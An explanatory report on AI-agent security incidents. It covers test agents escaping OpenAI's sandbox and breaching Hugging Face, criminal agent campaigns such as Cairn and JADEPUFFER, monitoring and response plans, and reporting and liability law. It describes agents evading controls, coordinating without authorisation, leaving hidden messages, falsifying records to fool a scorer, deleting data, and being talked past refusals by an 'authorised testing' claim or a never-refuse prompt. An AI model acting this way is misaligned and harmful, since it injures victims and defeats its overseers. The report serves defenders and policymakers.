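AI made a clearer difference afterwards. The responders had a log of more than 17,000 actions, too many to reconstruct by hand quickly enough to be useful. They used AI agents to analyse all of it, and within hours they had a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this work would usually take days.

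The investigation's thoroughness mattered as well as its speed. The attacking agents had disguised their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. Cancelling only the credentials found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Hugging Face had first tried to do this analysis with leading models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. Analysing an attack requires giving the model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish this from preparing an attack. Noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune also reports that they were Anthropic's.

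The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, where no provider could block their requests. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Sending them to a provider would have created another copy to protect.

At the time, Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own defenders had to follow one. It guessed that the attacker had tricked a provider's model or was running an open-weight one. In fact, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for its own test, but the responders were at the same disadvantage in all three cases.

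Hugging Face shared its experience with providers but does not conclude that they should drop their safeguards. It advises defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that security teams should test their AI tools on real malicious material in advance, because a harmless exercise may never trigger a refusal. This is sound advice for a company such as Hugging Face, which has suitable hardware and people who know how to use it. A hospital or a small firm may have neither, and would depend more on a provider giving vetted defenders access to a less restricted model.

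### How both companies cleaned up

Hugging Face had to remove an intruder from its systems, while OpenAI also had to deal with the intruder itself.

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Cut the agents' network access and cancelled the credentials they had taken | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones, cut research machines off from the internet, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents used for messages |
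| Eradication | Closed the flaws that let the agents in and removed their footholds | Deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, removed their files from the outside storage account, and locked away the models |
| Recovery | Rebuilt affected machines, replaced further credentials as a precaution, and checked that its published software was clean | Rebuilt the affected systems, removed the shared service from the test environment for good, and let models return to work case by case |

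Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had been using as a base. Victims rarely obtain an attacker's logs while they are still responding to an intrusion, and these logs made much of the later reconstruction possible.

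The company eventually rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* takes this figure from *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote with input from Hugging Face. The agents had scattered pieces of test code across the systems, and the team struggled to distinguish them from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so it rebuilt any machine it had doubts about. In comments published by the security training organisation SANS, a co-author of the post-mortem recommends this approach generally, because agents can produce so much false evidence, even unintentionally, that rebuilding from a known good copy is safer than tracing every step of the attack.

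OpenAI's experience supports this advice. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the shared service to regain administrator access. These agents had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and did not need to establish their own foothold. AISI had a similar problem when its agents found one another's messages on GitHub. Agents may use anything useful that other agents leave behind, so eradication has to cover an agent's notes as well as its malicious software.

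The flaws in the shared service also put other companies that used the same software at risk. OpenAI helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's next release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concludes that companies should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs people directing it throughout. It expects criminals to use large groups of cooperating agents on purpose, and to do so more effectively than the agents in this case. For its own research systems, it is restricting internet access, running untrusted code in stronger isolation, and adding several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still work.

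The most important changes for incident response concern who stops a run and when. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and to check how it uses its tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the staff paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

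Under these rules, staff now need a reason to let a run continue. In June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the same limits had applied on 19 July, staff would have heard by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents began reading the 956 secrets at 14:43.

It is less certain that the rules would have changed the decision of 27 June. Staff knew then that the activity was real and roughly what the agents were doing, but did not see it as a reason to stop. A 30-minute deadline does not help if the person who meets it considers hacking normal in a hacking test. To address this, OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. It will include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents, both of which were visible in June. The company also plans to specify which teams take part in a response, and who may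 pause work, isolate systems, warn outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents were very open in their reasoning, and a monitor that reads it would have had plenty to find. The agents falsified records of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, mostly in small trials, but they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed no interest in altering their reasoning. However, OpenAI has improved its methods with this attack in mind, so catching it in hindsight is an easy test. A model that kept its plans out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

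The safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products might have prevented much of this. In early experiments, the company found that models tried to break into outside systems less than a hundredth as often when it gave them the harness and instructions from its coding product. This is reassuring about ordinary customers but less so about misuse, because attackers who build their own harness also write their own instructions.

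These measures take time and computing power. OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, according to The Rundown AI. It also delayed its next model, Astra, which it began to roll out in early September (Fortune, 2026). *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the researchers who studied the attack do not expect better security controls alone to prevent another, because agents keep getting more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since its plan also includes training models to respect boundaries and correcting them sooner when they do not.

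### What OpenAI's report leaves out

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the report does not explain why they did not. It omits what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, whom they consulted and who approved the restart on 7 July, although these decisions mattered more than any flaw in the software.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether its wording encouraged them. OpenAI's report contains no code and none of the real messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's timeline has much more of the evidence that other defenders could use. Forlini also criticises the monitoring, which left OpenAI unaware of the breach for a week.

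The outside investigation could not fill these gaps, because OpenAI had limited it to the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's response, its planned repairs, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the later attack on its own systems. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or have access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings. The evidence about what the agents did is therefore strong, but OpenAI's account of its own response is mostly unverified.

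Some security specialists think that talk of an AI breakthrough hides an ordinary mistake. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the incident an operational failure because OpenAI isolated its agents from each other and then connected them all to one shared service with network access. He points out that web browser designers have long assumed that somebody will eventually break out of a sandbox, and plan for it. The record largely supports his account of the cause. His argument is less convincing as a reason to play down what the agents did, since they found previously unknown flaws in that service and, after OpenAI had repaired it once, got through again within about a day.

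In July the SANS Internet Storm Center warned readers to treat OpenAI's account as possible marketing until someone corroborated it, because a model that can escape and hack another company looks impressively capable. Hugging Face's logs and the transcripts have since confirmed that the attack happened much as OpenAI described.

Legal action may yet answer the remaining questions about June. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its internal documents.

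## Attacks that no single provider can switch off

Once OpenAI knew about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it could stop them, because it controlled the model, the harness and the machines they ran on. A criminal can instead combine an open-weight model, a free harness and a few rented servers, each from a different supplier. No supplier then sees the whole operation, and the attacker can replace any of them.

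Attackers don't have to run an openly released model themselves. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026 under a licence that lets anybody download and use it, as Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The model has 552 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, but many companies run it and sell access. In October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 of them. A seller can ban a customer it catches hacking, but the customer can then switch to any of the other 30.

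### The Cairn campaign

The best-documented example was discovered because the attackers left their control panels open to the internet. In September 2026, Gambit Security reported finding three harnesses, Hermes, Strix and Cairn, on a criminal's server. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) describes Fagerland's follow-up investigation for another security company, NorForge. Such harnesses often have a web control panel, which users don't always protect with a password. Fagerland looked for these panels with Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected devices.

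From about 2 October he found more than 20 open Cairn panels that were probably malicious, and he could read what the agents behind them were doing. He also found panels belonging to legitimate security testers, which exposed their clients' weaknesses.

Cairn is a harness that can work on any problem with a defined goal. The user gives it a starting point and an objective. Its agents then alternate between establishing facts and deciding what to try next. They post each fact on a board that all the agents on that project can read, and the user can add hints to it.

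Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking hacker or group. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, that this campaign began on 25 September. The agents' instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had targeted more than 1,200 online shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

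Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* that a successful break-in took about 23 hours on average, and that some jobs ran for more than five days. The successful break-ins alone took about 2,300 hours in total, which would be more than three months if done one after another. The attacker completed them in three weeks by running many at once.

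People still made some of the decisions, such as targeting busy shops, apparently to gain lasting access to their payment systems and make money from it later. Software checked that each shop accepted orders before an agent began attacking it. After that, the agents needed no supervision, which surprised Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

Much of the evidence for the 100 break-ins comes from the agents' own reports, and agents can exaggerate, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. NorForge independently confirmed some of the break-ins. It found a working web shell (a hidden page that lets an outsider put files on the server) on the site of a large parts supplier.

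Reuters identified victims from the panels and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said it had contained the attack, which had hit a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by an outside supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other victims did not reply. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took.

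It isn't clear whether Anthropic's models did any of the hacking. Satter describes the campaign as apparently using a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, but Claude Code is a harness that people can connect to another company's model. *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) reports that one of the worker programs on the panels was named "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash", which suggests that Claude Code, or something compatible with it, was sending its requests to DeepSeek's model. Another name pointed to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that run models. Fagerland cautions that these names are only clues, and he had no bills to check them against. If the names are accurate, Anthropic may have had no account to ban and no requests to inspect.

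### Who could have ended it

NorForge worked with Reuters to warn the victims. This was the most useful step available because, as in the GTG-1002 case, only the victims could remove the access the attacker already had. It was also urgent, because the panels displayed hundreds of stolen passwords, keys and other secrets, and any criminal who ran the same searches as Fagerland could have collected them. An automated check found that 11 per cent of the secrets still worked. Neither NorForge nor Reuters has said how many victims they reached.

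The next step was to take down the panels. A panel holds the list of targets and the facts the agents have gathered, so removing it should interrupt every attack that depends on it. NorForge could only ask the companies hosting the servers to do this. The main attacker seemed to prefer one hosting network, Cgi Global Limited, so that company might have stopped much of the campaign by cooperating. But some panels were still online during NorForge's investigation, and Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) notes that their removal depended on the hosts. NorForge kept the panels' addresses secret in the meantime to protect the victims. There have been no public reports since then of a host taking down a panel.

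Even a complete takedown would probably have gained only a little time. Cairn is free, the instructions were short, and new panels kept appearing while Fagerland was searching. An attacker who loses a panel also learns that somebody has been watching, and may put a password on the next one. Researchers would then lose the list of victims that made the warnings possible. But the agents were trying more than 50 new shops a day, so continuing to watch also put more shops at risk. The best compromise is probably to copy the victims' details, start warning them and request the takedown immediately.

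The panels also seemed to let any visitor interfere with the agents, but Antipov reports that the researchers chose not to test this. Tampering with someone else's server is illegal in many countries, even if the owner is a criminal, so police with a warrant would be better placed to try it.

The companies selling access to the model could have banned the accounts behind the campaign. An account that spends weeks asking how to break into hundreds of shops should be fairly easy to recognise, even without seeing the panels. Satter's story includes no comment from DeepSeek or Anthropic, and there is no public report of a ban.

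Cairn's developer, who uses the name le1xia0, has even less control and cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The developer wrote on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks". *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cairn's standard prompts include an instruction never to refuse a task. The developer could remove that instruction from future versions, but attackers could easily put it back.

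Security teams can search their own records for the addresses of attackers' servers without anybody's cooperation. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* lists addresses linked to another attack harness. These addresses are useful until the attackers move to different servers.

### What each break-in cost

Fagerland estimates that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge for using a model. That is about $4 for each of the 1,200 attempts. The cost of a successful break-in is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. With 100 successes, it is $50.

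| Case | Cost per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $4.17 | 1 in 12 | $50 |
| Success rate halved | $4.17 | 1 in 24 | $100 |
| Price of the model doubled | $8.33 | 1 in 12 | $100 |
| Success rate cut to a tenth | $4.17 | 1 in 120 | $500 |

At DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens, four dollars would buy more than six million tokens, enough text to fill dozens of novels. Agents also reread the same instructions and earlier results at almost every step, and DeepSeek charges only $0.003 per million tokens for this repeated input.

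These figures are rough. NorForge had no data on how many tokens the agents used, and rounds its estimates to $5 per attempt and a 10 per cent success rate, which also gives $50 per break-in. If half of the break-ins that the agents reported were false, each real one cost $100. The estimate also leaves out the cost of servers and of the work of choosing targets.

Whether a higher cost deters a thief depends on what a break-in earns. If access to a shop is worth $75, a thief makes a profit when each break-in costs $50 and a loss when it costs $100. Halving the success rate doubles the cost from $50 to $100, so it should end the campaign or shift it to easier targets. If access is worth $1,000, the same change only reduces the profit from $950 to $900 per break-in. The thief would have reason to continue until fewer than about one attempt in 240 succeeded.

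Nobody has published what the Cairn attacker earned. In the campaign that Gambit described in September, agents stole at least 600,000 payment card records from about 25 companies, or roughly 24,000 each. Even at one cent a card, that would be $240 per break-in. So halving the success rate would probably not deter thieves who steal cards on this scale, though it might deter those who break into small sites with little to sell.

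Halving the success rate would still protect people, because the same 1,200 attempts would claim about 50 victims instead of 100. But a thief who runs the agents on stolen API keys pays nothing for tokens, so neither failed attempts nor higher prices would add much to the thief's costs.

Spies are even harder to deter, because their break-ins don't have to pay for themselves. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a separate set of attacks through Cairn in August and September. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links them with moderate confidence to Chinese intelligence gathering. The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at 10. When an attack with DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash model failed, they apparently tried again with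 the larger V4 Pro, whereas a thief with a $4 budget would have moved on to another shop.

Ten successes against 19 targets is a far higher success rate than one in 12, but the two campaigns aren't directly comparable. Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or theft of data, while the agents attacking the shops were mainly trying to run commands on the server. The spies had also prepared more. At least one task came with the addresses of a company's remote-access gateways and several shared passwords.

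Most of the flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords and old bugs. The attackers told the models that the work was authorised testing, and according to Zorz, neither DeepSeek's models nor GLM 5.2 refused. Hugging Face's responders also turned to GLM 5.2 in July when Anthropic's safeguards blocked them, which helps explain why people disagree about restricting open-weight models.

### An agent that settings kept out

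In an earlier investigation, Unit 42 followed a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran DeepSeek in Hermes, another open-source harness, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent exposed the operation when the hacker had it start a file server, because it shared the whole home directory, including its own logs, the hacker's API keys and the list of targets.

The log of one session, on 7 May 2026, contains a single instruction from the hacker. The agent picked a serious published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It then downloaded attack code that somebody else had written, searched 84 installations, and found one running a vulnerable version. But the attack also required either automatic login or the identifier of a public workflow, and this installation offered neither.

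The agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort and looked for a flaw in a more widely used product. It chose n8n, which automates office tasks and had about 25,000 visible installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, but the agent found only forms that required a login. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 other installations and again found nothing it could use.

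All four systems were running software with a known flaw, but their settings kept the agent out. Unit 42 rightly calls this a narrow margin, because weaker settings would have let the agent in. Still, an ordinary precaution worked against an agent that could research new attacks and change its plan.

Every confirmed success in this case came from the hacker's manual work, not from the agent. Using ordinary scanners and scripts, the hacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment, ran commands on 11 other systems, and spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia. Unit 42 nonetheless credits the agent with hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 40 machines it probed.

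The case also shows that one provider's ban may achieve little. The hacker had also set up Claude Code and Codex, and reached them through an outside service that made the requests harder to trace. Claude Code's records contain only connection tests. OpenAI's safeguards refused some requests, and before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, the company had disabled an account it believes was linked to the hacker. But the attacking agent ran on DeepSeek, which the hacker used through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek was therefore best placed to stop the agent, and Unit 42 does not report that it did.

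### JADEPUFFER, an extortion case with an unknown model

On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed an attack by an extortion operator it named JADEPUFFER. Nobody has publicly identified the model behind the attack, so no provider could be asked to ban the account, if there was one. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that entered a Langflow server through an old flaw, searched it for credentials and then attacked a separate live database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin.

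Paying would not have recovered the records. The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Its code also contained a comment that the deleted databases had been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. In one attack that Gambit described, an agent covering its tracks deleted 180 database tables, including the backups. These look like mistakes, because an extortionist normally needs to be able to return the data. They make a backup that the attacker can't reach more important than negotiation.

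Clark makes a good case that a model wrote and ran the commands. Most of them came with explanations of their purpose, which people seldom write in code they will use once. After one failed login, the agent worked out the cause and sent a correct fix in 31 seconds. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct commands in a short period.

It is much less clear what a person did. Somebody set up the agent and presumably told it to extort money. The agent logged into the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so its operator may have supplied the password. The Bitcoin address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data, but it also belongs to a real wallet with 737 transactions. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it cannot say whether the address came from the model or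 the operator. Clark writes that a model drove the operation "end-to-end". The 31-second repair is good evidence that no person typed it, but it doesn't show who chose the victim.

Sysdig published the addresses of two servers linked to the attack. Other companies can block those addresses, and the servers' hosts can investigate, but Clark does not report that either server was taken down.

Sysdig assesses JADEPUFFER as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". Security vendors have an interest in claiming a first, which attracts customers and press coverage, and their reports often recommend their own products. Unit 42's account of the Hermes hacker, for example, ends with a list of what Palo Alto Networks sells. ThreatDown, another security vendor, points to an earlier "first" from August 2025, when Anthropic described a criminal using Claude Code to extort several organisations.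 Sysdig's claim therefore depends on a narrower definition, in which the agent runs the whole extortion itself, and the unexplained password leaves some doubt that this agent did.

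## Response plans, reporting duties and liability

Ordinary incident response depends on being able to isolate the affected machines or shut the attacker out. If an agent is running in too many places for that, the remaining options include cutting networks and closing data centres, which would hurt people who have nothing to do with the attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for deciding when the benefits of such steps justify the harm.

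### A plan for losing control of an AI system

Gruetzemacher considers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and would be extremely difficult or impossible to bring back under control. In an adversarial incident, the system deliberately works against human control. An accidental incident arises from the way systems are connected, for example when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them.

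An accidental incident should end once the connection is broken. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. An adversary adapts, so people responding to an attack should escalate step by step, get approval from a higher level each time, and keep every measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

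| Severity | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: too little damage to justify restricting critical infrastructure | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| Class 1: enough damage to justify restrictions | Cut networks, deny the system computing power, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
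| Class 2: enough damage to justify widespread shutdown | Shut down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

A criminal's agent fits neither type, because it does what its operator wants. In practice it belongs with the adversarial agents, since the operator can adapt and start it again. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are also difficult to classify, because nobody had planned the attack but the agents worked hard to get around OpenAI's controls. Gruetzemacher insists on removing the threat before lifting any restriction, and the agents' quick return after OpenAI's first repair supports this.

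The plan is much less clear about who could order a network shutdown. Gruetzemacher writes only that escalation needs authorisation at the level of national security, and concedes that the plan leaves out international coordination. Governments already have some power over providers. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Lawfare senior editor Alan Rozenshtein calls such controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. Such controls work on a company that runs its own model, but they can't reach copies of an open-weight model on an attacker's servers.

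Gruetzemacher does not estimate what a shutdown would cost, but expects an outage lasting days to disrupt supply chains severely. Under the plan, a response is justified only if the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would do. By that rule, even the Cairn campaign, with about 100 victims in three weeks, would hardly justify disconnecting a whole country. A shutdown would also hinder victims, who need a working network to cancel credentials and install patches.

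Responders would find it hard to know whether a shutdown had worked. Each measure is supposed to last until somebody verifies that the threat is gone, but the plan does not cover verification. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides dormant copies on people's devices and restarts when the news reports that restrictions are ending. The surest remedies are to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the infrastructure. Even internally, OpenAI took six days to find the last running version of a model it thought it had shut down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download another copy, so responders can only confirm that the attack has stopped and that the attacker's way in is closed.

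The preparations Gruetzemacher recommends are easier to defend than the shutdowns, because most of them would be useful in any large outage. They include local circuit breakers, secure supplies of food and medicine, and power plants that people can switch off by hand.

### Building incident response into the agent

A circuit breaker can also be part of an agent's harness. Xiao, Sun and Chen (*AIR*, 2026) built one that detects harm, contains and repairs it, and tries to prevent it from happening again.

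With AIR, the operator writes rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies which tool triggers it, what harm to look for and how to repair it. For example, one rule has the agent check, whenever it runs Python code, whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, looks for others and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule describing the kind of plan that caused the harm, and AIR blocks similar plans in later tasks before the agent can act on them.

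Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on a coding agent, an agent acting in a simulated physical environment, and an agent using a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks and counted only the 757 in which the agent caused harm, since the agents refused or failed the rest. People judged whether AIR had responded properly.

| Agent | Tasks with harm | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
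|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 of 750 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 repairable cases | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated environment | 143 of 250 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 of 210 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair score for coding covers only 7 of the 25 kinds of harm. The others were irreversible, such as deleting files or posting them online. AIR checks for harm after each action, so it can't prevent the first instance. It works quickly, though, averaging 7 to 12 seconds for a check and 11 to 26 for a repair.

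AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but none of these tested the coding agent. The result is also consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of about 3.5 per cent, which would be a nuisance for a company running thousands of tasks a day. The checks made harmless tasks take about 40 per cent longer.

The detection rates are probably higher than an operator should expect in practice, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of harm they then tested. An operator can't write precise rules for harms it hasn't thought of. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85 per cent for the coding agent, and some rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

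AIR could still help an operator who wants the agent to behave. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, and a suitable AIR rule might have stopped them seconds after the first malicious submission. AIR gives no protection against criminals, who control the harness and can leave AIR out.

A company still controls the harness when an attacker hijacks its agent, so AIR may help. AIR detected 12 of 13 phishing incidents in the browser tests. But the same agent does the work and judges the result, so hidden instructions that mislead it about the task could also mislead it about the harm. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a separate check, but a hijacked agent may be confident and wrong, so using a separate check every time would be safer.

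### What the reporting laws cover

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives them 15 days from discovery. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred (New York State Legislature, *Section 1422*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also sets a 72-hour limit. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

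The laws define a critical safety incident by the same four descriptions. Misuse by outsiders is not a separate category, so it counts only if it fits one of them.

| Reportable incident | Whether misuse by an outsider counts |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, causes death or injury | Yes, if somebody is hurt |
| A model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight |
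| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Probably not, if the model is doing what its user wants |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Probably not, if the deception comes from the user |

The more closely a criminal supervises a cyberattack, the less likely it is to qualify under the law. The operators of GTG-1002 approved each break-in, so their campaign might not qualify however much damage it did. Cairn's agents worked with little oversight, but their attacks would qualify only if they caused over $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. That dollar threshold is more than 50 times the largest of the three ransom payments listed in CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the $19 million a law firm paid in 2026, though ransoms are only part of what victims lose.

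Even the attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable under California's law. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think only the fourth description could fit. They doubt that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since it injured nobody and cost little. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

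### Deadlines longer than the attacks

If the Hugging Face attack had counted as a reportable incident, the reports would have come too late to help stop it, because the agents had lost their access a week before OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible. Counting from that day, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August, both after OpenAI's public announcement.

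The exploit_agent attack took less than six hours, so a dozen like it would fit one after another within the 72-hour deadline. Cairn's successful break-ins took about 23 hours on average. Shortening the deadline to a day would therefore make little difference to containment, and it would occupy people who should be stopping the attack.

Reports are more useful for learning from an attack and warning the next target, but the laws on reporting are also weak. A report needs little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The public has no right to see it. State agencies may pass reports to other government bodies, but the laws do not require them to warn companies at risk. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and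 the other two states start theirs in 2028 and 2029.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking ability or a security failure, even if nobody is harmed. In urgent cases, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details later. They would also let companies combine reports and remove names. This would work well for misuse, because a provider that bans hundreds of accounts a year could describe the attackers' methods without filing hundreds of reports.

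Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year from 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check whether it follows its published safety plan, including its procedures for critical incidents. The company must publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed. An audit might have revealed why OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue on 27 June.

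These laws may not last, because the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the Act's ban on state rules could survive, leaving neither federal nor state rules in force.

Reporting between countries depends on agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could be valuable in an accident, because a government that learned its companies' agents were attacking the other country could say so before the other side assumed the attack was deliberate. It is less likely to help with espionage, since a government that sponsors hackers has little reason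 to admit it.

### Who should answer for an agent's crime

A person who sends an agent to break into a company intends the break-in, so existing criminal law fits reasonably well. The law is harder to apply when a company's agent attacks without instructions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a human who knowingly did the same would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but that the question is more complex for an autonomous agent.

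The security consultant Joseph Steinberg considers this distinction absurd. He told Fortune that an AI's owners take the profits and should face criminal charges when it hacks (Lake, 2026, *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*). He also thinks companies could easily have avoided many of the incidents by testing their models on computers with no internet connection.

The main legal objection is that the hacking law requires intent. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed unless the company had been at least reckless, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). He says the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would happen and go ahead anyway. A prosecutor would probably start with OpenAI's decision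 of 27 June, but the company could have known that agents were moving through an internal network without knowing that they would attack another company.

A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim would only have to show that the company failed to guard against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. However, Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the repairs instead of suing. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) calls this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and argues that the public therefore can't rely on victims to hold AI developers to account.

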